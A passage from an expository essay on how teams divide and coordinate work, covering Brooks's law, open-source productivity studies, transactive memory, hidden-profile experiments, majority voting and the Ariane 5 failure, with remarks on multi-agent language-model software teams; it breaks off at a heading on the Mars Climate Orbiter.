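Simon's parable of two watchmakers is a good reason to doubt this, because both work alone and understand their watches perfectly. Each watch has 1,000 parts. Tempus puts the parts together in one sequence, and the unfinished watch falls apart whenever the phone rings. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When Hora is interrupted, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

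Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of an interruption each time either of them adds a part. If p is that chance, the average number of additions needed to complete n parts in a row without interruption is

(1/(1 − p)ⁿ − 1)/p

For Tempus, n is 1,000 and the formula gives about 2.3 million additions per watch. Hora has to complete 111 subassemblies with n = 10, each of which takes about 10.6 additions, for a total of about 1,170. Tempus therefore needs about 2,000 times as long. (Simon's rougher calculation gives 4,000, because it leaves out most of the time Hora spends on successful assembly.)

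The exact ratio depends on invented numbers, but the advantage comes from keeping finished work when something goes wrong, not from any limit on Hora's understanding. Someone who understood a whole aircraft would still want to test its radio before installing it, replace a worn pump without taking out the engine, and prevent a fire in one engine from spreading. Manufacturers also reuse modules. Black & Decker designed standard components from which it could make a wide range of power tools.

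Parnas expected three benefits from modules: separate groups could work with little communication, programmers could change one part without changing the rest, and people could understand the system one part at a time. An unlimited mind would not need the last benefit, but it would still benefit from being able to change parts separately, and from dividing the work if one worker could not finish in time. Copies of a language model that work in parallel have separate context windows, so they need interfaces much as people do.

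However, modular designs can perform worse than integrated ones. The bicycle parts maker Shimano introduced an integrated set of drive components that worked better together than parts from different makers. Demand for the modular products disappeared, and their specialist makers left the market. A mind that could handle more dependencies would be freer to choose an integrated design like Shimano's when performance mattered more than easy replacement. So Colfer and Baldwin's explanation of why organizations mirror their products seems right, but it accounts for only some of the reasons to make a product modular.

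### The mirroring trap

A mirrored organization is well suited to the product it already makes. Colfer and Baldwin describe a "mirroring trap", in which a new technology creates dependencies across the old boundaries and the organization fails to respond.

Suppose the drone company has divided its teams by dependency, and someone invents software that steadies the picture without a gimbal by correcting each image with data about how the motors and frame just moved. The camera now depends heavily on components that belong to the flight team. But the flight team has never had to supply such data, and the imaging team's stabilization experts specialize in gimbals. Each team can go on improving its own components while a competitor builds a drone that doesn't need a gimbal.

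Something similar happened to makers of photolithographic equipment, the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon. According to Colfer and Baldwin, Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark found in 1990 that established firms could not absorb new designs that changed how the components worked together, and sometimes could not see the designs' advantages. In another case, aircraft engineers relied on working relationships that suited an earlier technology, and the resulting design flaws grounded two fleets. The review contains only five studies of the trap, so it is hard to say how common it is.

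The opposite mistake is to fix the boundaries before anyone understands the dependencies. All ten studies in which unmirrored organizations did badly involve this mistake. Ford, for instance, tried to have suppliers design whole sections of its cars, and failed because the sections depended on one another in ways the company hadn't yet worked out. Hyundai moved more slowly and appeared to be succeeding when Colfer and Baldwin wrote.

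Colfer and Baldwin recommend partial mirroring for industries where technology changes quickly. Under this arrangement, each group keeps to its own tasks but learns a good deal about its neighbors' fields. Companies that integrate complex products from many suppliers do the same when they "know more than they make". Firms that tried partial mirroring did well in all 20 studies that examined it, though the preference for studying successful firms weakens this evidence.

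Partial mirroring is hard because people have to spend years learning fields they don't practice. A language model already has that expertise, so it could make the strategy much easier and might recognize a threat from a neighboring field sooner. It would have less of an advantage in a case like Ford's, where somebody had to discover the dependencies by working on that particular car.

### Software written by agents

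Some developers arrange AI agents like the staff of a company. In ChatDev, for example, agents take the roles of executives, programmers, testers and designers. *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* (2026) argues that this imposes Conway's law where it need not apply. In its example, a product manager agent invents a needless feature. A human programmer might remember that the feature contradicts an earlier decision, but the programmer agent has no memory of that decision, so it builds the feature well and the tester agent approves it. The argument is plausible, but the scenario is hypothetical.

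Conway's law may also apply to the instructions that companies write for agents. *Arbiter* (2026) reports that the instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, contradict themselves about how to use a to-do list when saving finished code. The paper attributes this to separate teams adding to a shared document without checking the whole. That is a guess based on the finished text, since one careless author could produce the same contradiction.

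*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) proposes a proper test in which researchers would record which people talk to one another, which agents delegate work to which, and which agents share context. They would then check whether the links among agents help predict which parts of the software change together, after controlling for communication among the people.

The closest thing to a direct experiment is *The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026), in which agents wrote 51 small pieces of software, each consisting of stored data and several functions that used it. In one condition, a single agent wrote all the functions and could see the code that set up the data. In the other, two agents who could not see that code wrote alternate functions without communicating, and a program pasted the results together.

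With full written specifications, the single agent's software passed 89 percent of the tests and the pair's passed 58 percent. When the agents had only the names of the functions and their inputs, the figures fell to 56 and 25 percent. Both agents in a pair were copies of the same model, so the gap can't come from a difference in expertise. Chacón Sartori estimates that the hidden code lowered the pair's score by 11 percentage points and that dividing the work lowered it by another 16.

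The result supports Conway's claim that parts rarely fit unless their designers have agreed on an interface, but the size of the gap is a poor guide to ordinary projects. Chacón Sartori told one agent to always store data as lists and the other to always use dictionaries, so that conflicts would be common. The experiment also divided the work about as badly as possible. Parnas had advised keeping a data structure in the same module as all the functions that directly use it, and the experiment split those functions between the two agents.

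## Brooks's law and the cost of communication, from 1975

Conway noticed that as a group grows, the number of possible links between people grows faster than the number of people. Frederick Brooks, who wanted one mind behind each design for the sake of its conceptual integrity, worked out how those links affect a schedule. *The Mythical Man-Month* states what programmers now call Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Brooks introduced it as an outrageous oversimplification. Later studies mostly find a milder effect, in which each person produces less as a team grows but the team as a whole still produces more.

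### What a new colleague costs

In Brooks's example, a task should take three people four months, or 12 person-months, but the first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one. If the manager misjudged only that quarter, 9 person-months of work remain with two months left. Finishing on time would take four and a half people, so the manager hires two more.

One of the three experienced people spends the third month training the newcomers. The other two complete two person-months of work, which leaves seven. The team also has to divide the work among five people instead of three, which wastes some of the work already done and makes testing the combined parts take longer. With a month to go, five people have more than seven person-months of work left. Brooks concludes that the product will be just as late as if nobody had joined.

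The training alone doesn't justify that conclusion. Without help, the original three people would finish at the end of the fifth month. Between the end of training and that date, the enlarged team could put in ten person-months, and it needs seven. Hiring therefore fails to help only if re-dividing the work, extra testing and extra discussion use up the remaining three person-months. That could easily happen, but Brooks was relying on experience and had no measurements of this extra work.

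According to Brooks, newcomers have to learn the project's technology, goals, strategy and plan. Only the technology is expertise and the rest is project context, so a newcomer who already knew every relevant field would still need some of that month. The book's endnotes, in O'Reilly's *Notes and References*, include two rules of thumb from managers of the time. Vyssotsky of Bell Laboratories thought a large project could grow by about 30 percent a year before its informal communication suffered. Corbató of MIT expected a long project to lose and replace 20 percent of its people each year, so even a project of constant size has to keep training newcomers.

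### A week of half-hour conversations

Communication continues after the training ends. Each of n people has n − 1 colleagues, but n(n − 1) includes every pair twice, so the number of pairs is n(n − 1)/2. A team of five has 10 pairs, and a team of fifty has 1,225.

Suppose everyone on a project works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of it with each colleague. The useful hours left to the whole team are

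n(40 − 0.5(n − 1))

| People | Links | Useful hours per person | Useful hours in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10 | 38 | 190 |
| 20 | 190 | 30.5 | 610 |
| 40 | 780 | 20.5 | 820 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 15.5 | 775 |
| 60 | 1,770 | 10.5 | 630 |

When a team of 20 adds a person, the newcomer contributes 30 useful hours a week, but the 20 existing members each lose half an hour communicating with them, so the team gains only 20 hours. At that rate, the 41st person adds nothing, and everyone hired after that lowers the team's total useful hours, even when fully trained.

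The half hour is an invented figure, and few people on a team of 60 would talk to all 59 others every week. Managers can prevent most of those conversations by deciding who needs to talk to whom.

### What a hierarchy saves and what it loses

Each link in the example takes one hour of work a week, half from each person. Suppose the manager divides the 60 people into ten groups of six and lets only the group leaders talk across groups. Each group then has 15 links and the leaders have 45 among themselves, for a total of 195 instead of 1,770. Useful hours rise from 630 to 2,205 a week. A modular design can save more time, because it leaves the leaders little to discuss.

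The calculation leaves out communication between people in different groups, whose messages now go through both leaders. Staats, Milkman and Fox note in *The team scaling fallacy* (2012) that misunderstanding becomes more likely as information passes through more people, since each may interpret it according to their own background.

A leader also has to shorten the message without knowing which details the recipient will need. Suppose a soil specialist calculates that a bridge footing will settle by one inch if the groundwater stays at its present level. The leader reports only "one inch" to the other leaders, while another group is designing a drainage pond that will raise the groundwater. Anyone in that group would have seen the problem at once if they had known about the condition. A leader who understood drainage as well as soils would be more likely to include the condition, but might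 still leave it out if nobody had mentioned the pond.

### Simulated projects and Lego

Experiments on Brooks's law are difficult because few companies would add people to late projects at random. Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick instead used a computer model whose equations linked hiring, training, communication and progress. In their simulations, adding people to a late project always made it more expensive but didn't always make it later, because people who joined early enough had time to contribute more work than was lost to training them. Abdel-Hamid used the same kind of model in *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation* and found that the rates at which people leave, arrive and learn the job can raise a project's cost and duration by as much as 40 to 60 percent. If the model's assumptions about training and communication are right, these results show when the law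 would hold.

Staats and colleagues directly measured the disadvantage of a larger team by randomly assigning business students to teams of two or four and timing them as they built Lego models.

| Model | Team size | Average labor (person-minutes) | Average time on the clock (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 pieces | 2 | 36 | 18 |
| 50 pieces | 4 | 53 | 13 |
| 188 pieces | 2 | 72 | 36 |
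| 188 pieces | 4 | 112 | 28 |

The teams of four used about 50% more labor but finished about 25% sooner. The comparison is more reliable for the larger model, because 20 of the 67 teams building the smaller one ran out of time and the researchers recorded 30 minutes, the time limit, as their finishing time.

Staats and colleagues also asked people to predict the labor. For the larger model, outsiders guessed 50 person-minutes for a pair and 47 for a team of four, so they expected the larger team to need no extra labor. The error was larger among those who thought more about dividing the work than about coordinating it. Sales staff at a software company, who estimated labor for a living, also underestimated it by more on projects with larger teams. Such errors may be one reason managers keep adding people to late projects.

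### Why open-source studies disagree

Open-source projects publish a record of every change to their code, which lets researchers compare output across hundreds of teams. Two groups with members at ETH Zurich did this and reached opposite conclusions.

In *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?*, Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014) studied 164 projects and found that output grew roughly as the number of active developers to the power 4/3. Doubling the developers multiplied output by about 2.5, so each person produced about a quarter more. But Ingo Scholtes and colleagues studied 58 projects and found that output per person fell as teams grew.

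The two studies counted different things. Sornette and colleagues compared the number of people who changed the code in a five-day period with the number of changes in the same five days. Scholtes and colleagues counted everyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days, and measured output by how many characters the team changed in a week. By that definition, someone who corrects one spelling mistake in January is still a team member in September. Popular projects attract many such people, which lowers average output per person even if nobody slows anyone else down. The five-day method can err in the opposite direction, because more people may be active before a release and each may make more changes, and the higher output per person can then look like the effect of a bigger team.

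Both sides suggested that the choice of projects explained the disagreement, since Scholtes and colleagues had picked only large ones. Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tested this by applying each method to the other group's projects. Using Sornette's method, they found rising output per person in 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects. Using Scholtes's method, they found falling output per person in 130 of the 159 Sornette projects they could trace. The methods evidently explained more of the disagreement than the choice of projects did.

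Gut and Goldman traced part of the difference to a flaw in each method:

- Sornette and colleagues apparently averaged only the statistically significant results for each project, which tended to exclude periods when team size made little difference.
- Scholtes and colleagues included each project's first months, when one or two people often upload a large amount of code written earlier. This makes small teams look extraordinarily productive.

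Correcting both flaws and applying both methods to all the projects cut the disagreement about in half.

Even a real increase in output per person need not come from collaboration. In *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Maillart and Sornette (2016) point out that a few people do most of the work in open-source projects, which makes averages misleading. Suppose the share of developers who make more than r changes is about 1/r^(3/4). The most active of c developers then makes about c^(4/3) changes, the same power that Sornette and colleagues found for whole teams. A larger team would produce more per person simply because it is more likely to include someone exceptionally productive. Sornette and colleagues had proposed both this explanation and one based on collaboration, but did not determine which was right.

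Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), including Scholtes, chose the projects for *Big Data = Big Insights?* more carefully. They sampled 201 projects across the full range of sizes, from two developers to more than 1,700, and removed the largest and smallest changes. Among projects with similar patterns of collaboration, teams twice as large produced 22 to 30 percent less per member. Doubling a team would still raise total output by 40 to 56 percent, so this is evidence of diminishing returns rather than of Brooks's law in its original form. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!...I did it again*, repeated the analysis on ten projects with four tools for extracting the records. The conclusion held each time, although many of the underlying numbers differed between tools.

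Team size alone explained less than 15 percent of the variation in output per member. Gote and colleagues also found much lower output in teams whose members spent more of their time editing one another's code. Someone who edits a colleague's code may know the programming language just as well but still has to find out why the colleague wrote it that way. The lower output may therefore come from a lack of project context, though code that many people have to edit may also be harder to work on for other reasons.

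Results from commercial software are less clear. Gut and Goldman describe an analysis of industry data in which Lavazza and colleagues could not, in most cases, establish whether larger projects were more efficient or less efficient.

### Lost coordination and lost effort

People in groups may also produce less because they don't try as hard. Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, reported in 1913 that people pulling a rope together each contributed less as the group grew. They may have pulled at slightly different moments or relied on each other to pull. The psychologist Ivan Steiner later described a group's actual output as its potential output minus "process losses", and distinguished losses of coordination from losses of motivation.

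Bibb Latané and colleagues separated the effects of lower effort and poor coordination by asking people to shout. According to Entrepreneur, people in groups of six produced 36 percent of the sound they could make alone. Others, who only believed they were shouting with a group, had nobody to coordinate with but still reached only 74 percent. Lower effort thus accounts for 26 points of the 64-point drop, and poor coordination presumably accounts for most of the rest.

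In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016) studied a task more like a complex project than shouting is. They gave 47 teams of between 1 and 32 people an hour to map typhoon damage in the Philippines from 1,567 Twitter messages. Team members had to discard irrelevant messages, classify and locate each report of damage, and check one another's entries. The researchers scored each map from 0 to 1 for both accuracy and completeness.

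People in the largest teams put in about 30 percent less effort than people working alone, even though pay depended partly on each person's own active time. People in large teams also shifted from classifying reports to the easier job of discarding messages. But the maps kept improving as teams grew, up to the largest size. Many members of the largest teams complained that there were too many people to coordinate and that a smaller team would have done better.

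To find out whether working together helped, Mao and colleagues pooled the maps of people who had worked alone. Small pools generally scored higher than real teams of the same size, as one would expect if people in teams try less hard. But among groups of 16 or more, the real teams averaged 0.54 and the pools 0.35. People working alone had produced duplicate and contradictory reports, while team members could see and correct one another's entries. The comparison somewhat favors the teams because nobody edited the pooled maps, and a single editor might have removed many of the contradictions.

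The mapping and Lego experiments show that people can coordinate well enough for a larger team to finish sooner or produce more, at least on short tasks that are easy to divide. They did not test what happens when people join late. Everyone was assigned to a team at or near the start, and no job lasted long enough for much project context to build up.

### Working alone, or as many copies

A single worker has no communication links to maintain and no teammates to leave the work to. In the staffing example, that worker has all 40 hours for useful work. Twenty people together have 610 useful hours, so the single worker would have to be about 15 times as fast as each of them to keep up.

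Brooks did a similar calculation for OS/360, which took about 5,000 person-years. He imagined a team of ten programmers, each seven times as productive as a mediocre one, and generously assumed that needing less communication would make them another seven times as productive. The team would still need 5,000/(10 × 7 × 7), or about ten years, by which time the system might be obsolete. One such programmer would need a century, so Brooks proposed surgical teams instead.

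A language model could escape this limit by working much faster than a person or by running many copies of itself. Copies that start with the same text in their context windows would need little of the training in Brooks's example. They would still need to communicate once they made separate decisions, but a message between agents may take far less time than a half-hour exchange between two people.

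Copying doesn't help with steps that have to be done in order. Brooks gave debugging as an example, because programmers often can't look for the next fault until they have fixed the last one. A faster worker can shorten such a sequence even though a larger team can't, unless the delay comes from something other than the work, such as waiting for a bridge's concrete to harden.

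## Teams that work as a mind, and teams that fail to share, from 1985

The time a team spends on messages is worthwhile if it lets the team know or work out something that no member could alone. In 1985 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and two colleagues argued that close groups do this routinely, by dividing up what their members have to remember. In the same year two other psychologists described groups that together had every fact they needed but usually chose wrongly. Whether a group succeeds seems to depend partly on how well its members know what the others know.

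### Knowing who knows what

Wegner used the term transactive memory for a group's shared knowledge of which member knows what. The original definition, quoted in *Transactive Memory Systems* (2013), covers both the members' own memories and the communication that connects them. A structural engineer working on a bridge doesn't need to remember the drilling results, only that the soil specialist has them. The engineer also knows where to send new information, and can pass a letter about groundwater to the soil specialist and forget about it.

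Researchers usually measure specialization, credibility and coordination, which *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) credits to Kyle Lewis. Members have to remember different things, trust one another's knowledge and combine it without much confusion. A structural engineer who doesn't trust the soil specialist will redo the specialist's work. If each of them believes the other is watching the groundwater, it will go unwatched.

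In the best-known test, from 1995, Diane Liang, Richard Moreland and Linda Argote taught people to assemble a transistor radio, either individually or in groups of three. A week later, everyone had to recall the procedure and build a radio in a group of three. Those who had trained together stayed in the same group, while those who had trained alone worked with strangers. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios.

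The groups that did better knew which members were good at which part of the job. They had no advantage in expertise, because everyone had learned the same job. Moreland and Argote ran later experiments to check whether getting on better also helped explain the result. People who trained in one group and then had to work in another lost the benefit, and team-building exercises didn't produce it.

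In a review of later research, Lewis and Herndon (2011) report that laboratory and field studies have consistently linked transactive memory with better group performance. The field studies are harder to interpret, because people on a successful team have good reason to trust one another's knowledge, whatever caused the success.

A manager can't create a transactive memory just by assigning topics. Wegner and colleagues later asked people to memorize a list of facts, each paired with either their dating partner or a stranger. When nobody was assigned topics, the couples remembered more than the strangers. When the experimenters told each person which topics to remember, the couples did worse than the strangers, presumably because the instructions conflicted with how they already divided topics between them. Transactive memory is project context about people, so it takes time to build, and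 part of it is lost when someone leaves.

### A cockpit that remembers its speeds

A team can also keep part of its memory in its tools. The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins called this distributed cognition, in which people and their equipment can together do what we would normally call remembering or calculating. *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (Hutchins, 1995) follows a single task in a McDonnell Douglas MD-80 airliner.

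An airliner's wings are shaped for fast flight. To fly slowly enough to land, the crew extends slats and flaps, which make the wing larger. Each wing setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the plane's weight. Below that speed, the plane gets dangerously close to losing lift. Extending everything early would reduce that risk but put a heavy load on the flaps, so the crew has to change each setting at close to the right speed.

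1. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while the crew still has little to do, the pilot who isn't flying reads the plane's weight from an instrument panel. Suppose it is 121,600 pounds.
2. This pilot opens a booklet of cards at 122,000 pounds and props it where both pilots can see it. The card gives a minimum of 227 knots for the bare wing, 177 with the slats out and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees, and a landing speed of 128 with the flaps at 40 degrees.
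3. The same pilot reads the speeds aloud. Each pilot then slides four small markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds on the edge of their own airspeed dial.
4. When the plane slows down ten or fifteen minutes later, the pilot flying watches the needle. As it nears a marker, this pilot calls for the next wing setting, and the other one checks the speed and moves the handle.

Engineers calculated the safe speeds years earlier, so neither pilot has to work one out or keep it in mind. Anyone who picks the card for the right weight gets the right speeds, and the pilots then only have to see whether a needle is close to a marker. Hutchins concludes that the markers are part of how the cockpit as a whole remembers, and that they don't improve a pilot's own memory at all.

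Some of the cockpit's functions were unplanned. During the final approach, the pilot who isn't flying must call out any difference of more than five knots from the target speed. A marker shows the target, and its base is about ten knots wide, so the pilot can check for such a difference by looking at whether the needle still points at the marker. Boeing's engineers, who used a similar marker, chose that width to make it easy to find without ever hiding more than one large tick mark.

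Hutchins watched more than 100 flights and never saw a crew fail to set the speeds. That shows the procedure is reliable, but it doesn't show that two pilots are better than one, since a pilot alone could use the same card and markers. A lone pilot would mainly lose the second pilot's check. If each pilot misreads a speed one time in a hundred and they read the card separately, both will get the same speed wrong about one time in 10,000. But if the second pilot copies the first one's dial, he copies any mistakes too. The final checklist guards against this by having both pilots compare their markers with the card as well as with each other's.

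### Groups that have the facts and don't use them

The cockpit works because the crew knows beforehand which facts matter and has a fixed way to pass them on. Committees often have neither. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked students in groups of four to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Each candidate had 16 facts, which other students had rated as good, bad or neutral. Candidate A was the best overall, but in one version of the experiment no member could have known this from their own copy:

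| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good points in the full profile | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Bad points in the full profile | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Good points each member read | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Bad points each member read | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Each member read about a different two of A's eight good points, so the group had all eight between them. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The instructions warned the students that others in their group might have different information.

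When everyone had all the facts, 83 percent of 18 groups chose A, compared with only 18 percent of the 38 groups in which the facts were divided among members. In the version shown in the table, discussion made things worse, raising support for B from 61 percent of the students to 75 percent. In another version, Stasser and Titus split the members between B and C, expecting the disagreement to bring out A's merits, but it didn't. All seven groups that chose A despite the divided facts had started with at least two members who preferred it.

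Part of the reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose each person who has read a fact has a 30 percent chance of bringing it up. A fact that only one member knows comes up 30 percent of the time. One that all four know comes up unless all four leave it out, and the chance that somebody mentions it is

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76

In the table's example, the group therefore hears on average 2.4 of A's good points and 3 of its bad ones, but 3 of B's good points and only 1.2 of its bad ones. B sounds clearly better, even though nobody has been stubborn or dishonest. The 30 percent figure is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on it. The problem is worse in larger groups. With eight members, a fact that everyone knows comes up 94 percent of the time, while a fact that only one member knows still comes up 30 percent of the time. This fits the experiments summarized in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony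 predicts effective information processing*, in which larger groups typically talked for longer and spent more of that time on what everyone already knew.

People also tend to argue for whatever they already prefer, as Stasser and Titus expected. Rothmund and colleagues (2011) note that even groups that discuss enough of the unshared facts give them little weight and focus on negotiating over members' preferences.

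Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 of these studies in 2012. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to make the best decision than groups whose members all had full information, according to the heart rate paper. Groups with a hidden profile also spent much more of the discussion on shared facts, as Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) note in *Consilience*. The eightfold figure is presumably a ratio of odds, because a ratio of success rates would mean that these groups succeeded at most 12.5 percent of the time, and several studies found higher rates. With a ratio of odds, if fully informed groups succeed 80 percent of the time, groups with a hidden profile succeed about 33 percent of the time.

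### Facts that matter only in combination

A newer experiment shows why someone might keep quiet about a decisive fact. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) gave groups of people three puzzles, including one about where to evacuate a town. Everyone knows that one refuge is across a bridge, that another is through a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to the third. One member also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third member knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a huge fire is blocking the truck. The bridge and the tunnel are therefore unsafe, and the right choice is the third refuge, a hill that can also be reached by a driveway.

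None of the four facts is alarming without its partner, so a sensible person might not bother to bring it up. Before discussion 12.5 percent of people chose correctly, and after it 38.5 percent did. With all the facts from the start, 60.4 percent did. Discussion therefore recovered a little more than half of what the division of facts had cost. (Teams of language models in the same study had similar trouble.)

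Hidden profiles are designed to be hard, and they probably make teams look worse than they are. Stasser and Titus called their setup the worst possible case because all the shared information favored the wrong choice. In most decisions, the facts everyone knows are a fair sample of the rest, so a group can do well by following its first impression. Stasser and Titus also took back the candidate descriptions before the discussion, so the students had to argue from memory, whereas engineers can bring their drawings to a meeting.

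Professional training doesn't remove the problem. Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998), in *Diagnosing groups*, had teams of three physicians diagnose two hypothetical cases. The physicians were more likely to mention facts that all three had read than facts only one had read, and they mentioned the shared facts earlier. Each physician could presumably understand any fact a colleague mentioned, so they differed in project context rather than expertise. Even a team whose members each knew every field would still have this problem.

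Familiarity may help groups share information. In Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale's *Group composition and decision making*, small groups tried to identify the culprit in a criminal case. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, because they mostly added up members' opinions. When the critical clues were divided among members, groups that included people who knew one another did better, because they pooled their information. This roughly fits the idea that transactive memory helps people ask the right colleague.

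Meeting in person may help too. In *Zooming in and Zoning out*, classroom teams had to pick a planet for a human colony using facts divided among their members. Teams that deliberated remotely made worse decisions than those that met in person. The remote classes were held because of the pandemic, though, so the video link may not be the only cause.

A procedure can also draw out what people know. Apollo's change board, for example, required a report from every group that a change would affect. That works when somebody already knows which groups are affected, but the evacuation puzzle is designed so that nobody does.

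### What several minds gain from different mistakes

A person who had all the facts would never face a hidden profile, but might still misjudge the facts. Several people can correct one another's mistakes if they don't all make the same ones. Suppose three judges are each right 80 percent of the time, independently of one another, and the majority decides. All three are right 51.2 percent of the time (0.8³), and exactly two are right 38.4 percent of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. With five such judges, the majority would be right 94.2 percent of the time.

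If the three judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80 percent of the time and two of the judges are redundant. If they give identical answers to half of the questions and judge the rest independently, the majority is right 84.8 percent of the time. The source of their mistakes therefore matters a great deal. People with different training who work separately will probably differ more than people who studied together. Copies of one language model share everything they learned in training, so a second copy is a weak check on the first, and even different models make many of the same mistakes.

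Voting has other limits. If three judges are each right only 40 percent of the time, their majority is right even less often, at 35.2 percent. Two weaker judges can also outvote an expert. If one judge is right 95 percent of the time and the other two are each right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 88.9 percent of the time, so the group would do better to let the expert decide. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* reports a similar pattern in experiments on pairs. Two people who were about equally good at a task did better together, while pairs of unequal ability did worse than their better member.

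Voting also fails when the judges' information overlaps. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people deciding whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two incriminating clues, and each also knows a different exonerating clue. Each person therefore has two clues for guilt and one for innocence, and votes guilty. If they pooled their clues, they would have three for innocence and two for guilt.

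So judges should work apart to keep their mistakes independent, but they have to talk in order to pool their facts. A group can get some of both benefits if its members write down their facts and conclusions before anyone speaks. The group then has a record of what each person thought independently, including facts that only one member knew.

### Are some groups more intelligent than others?

In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues tested whether a team has something like a general intelligence of its own. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as puzzles, moral judgments and negotiations. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, and a single statistical factor accounted for a little over 40 percent of the variation in their scores. This factor was only weakly related to the members' own intelligence. It was higher in groups whose members were better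 at reading other people's emotions and shared speaking turns more equally.

Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found nearly the opposite in 2017. In three studies with 312 people, the members' own intelligence accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups, and taking equal turns speaking made no difference. Woolley and others responded in 2021 by analyzing 22 studies with more than 1,300 groups. They again found a general factor and concluded that how members worked together mattered more than their individual skill. The 2021 analysis is much larger, but two of the five researchers from the original study also worked on it, so the dispute isn't over. All of these groups worked on short tasks in which nobody had years of specialized training, so the results are weak evidence about a team of engineers who couldn't do one another's jobs.

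### Adding a language model to the team

Some teams can now consult a language model as well as one another. This simplifies transactive memory, because nobody has to remember which colleague studied what. But people still need to know who has which piece of project context.

There is little direct evidence of how teams handle this. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* describes a study in which Bienefeld and colleagues observed intensive-care teams that had access to an AI diagnostic agent. Teams that used the agent as a source of knowledge came up with more new hypotheses, and their members spoke up more often, but only in teams that were already performing well. Perhaps a team needs to be good at asking questions and weighing the answers before another source of knowledge helps it much. A weaker team may not know what to do with the same information, as in a hidden profile.

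Knowing when to trust a model is also harder. The same paper describes a theory by Hopf and colleagues, in which people start to treat an agent as part of the group's memory once it has shown mastery of a task. A human specialist's good answers about soil are a reasonable sign that they will also answer well about foundations. But a model's good answers about soil don't show whether it has access to the latest drilling record for this site, and it may sound equally confident either way. *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (2026) concludes that researchers have not yet shown how transactive memory works in practice between people and these models, or whether the theory has to change to fit them.

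## Accidents at the boundaries between specialties, from the 1990s

In the evacuation puzzle, the facts that ruled out the bridge and the tunnel looked harmless until somebody combined them. Engineering projects can contain similar pairs of facts, and investigators have traced several accidents since the 1990s to pairs that nobody combined in time. A single mind that knew every field might have prevented these accidents, but that depends on who already had both facts, whether someone who had both would have seen the danger, and whether the project lacked expertise, project context or enough checking.

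### Ariane 5's first flight

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded on its first flight, on June 4, 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to software from the older Ariane 4:

1. Two identical guidance units, one of them a backup, measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Their design was almost the same as on Ariane 4.
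2. Part of the software aligned the sensors before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that engineers could restart an interrupted countdown without a new alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. Ariane 5 had no use for this feature, but the engineers kept it, apparently because they didn't want to change software that worked.
3. The software calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and stored it in a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 4 never came near that limit in its first 40 seconds. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number no longer fit.
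4. The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error. The backup shut down first, and the active unit followed less than a tenth of a second later.
5. The main computer treated the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data. It swung the nozzles to correct a turn that hadn't happened, and the rocket broke apart.

The engineers had looked for this kind of error. They identified seven variables that might become too large and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they believed those values would stay small. That was true of the speed variable on Ariane 4. The companies and agencies involved made this decision jointly and also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification.

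The board found no evidence that anyone had compared the variable with the trajectory. The project had both pieces of information, and comparing them takes no rare expertise. But people lacked project context and had no reason to worry about a function that did nothing useful in flight. The code contained no explanation of why the variable was unprotected, and the amount of documentation obscured the assumption from outside reviewers. A system that could read all of the documents might have found the assumption, but it would still have needed the trajectory.

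A test would have exposed the fault even if no one had suspected it. The project had planned to include the real guidance units in simulations of the whole flight, but dropped the plan in 1992, partly because it considered the units already qualified. When engineers simulated the flight after the accident, the software failed in the same way.

In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, Le Lann (1996) put the loss at about $370 million and disputed the board's emphasis on faulty software. Le Lann argued that programmers can't guess the specification of the part they are writing, so the fault lay with the systems engineering that should have given them a complete one. Le Lann wanted engineers to prove, before anyone builds the parts, that parts meeting their specifications will work together. Le Lann and the board disagreed less than this suggests, since the board also recommended putting trajectory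 data into specifications and giving the partners clearer lines of authority.

The backup unit could have taken over after a random breakdown, but it ran the same software and so made the same error. Copies of one language model also tend to make the same errors.

### Mars Climate Orbiter

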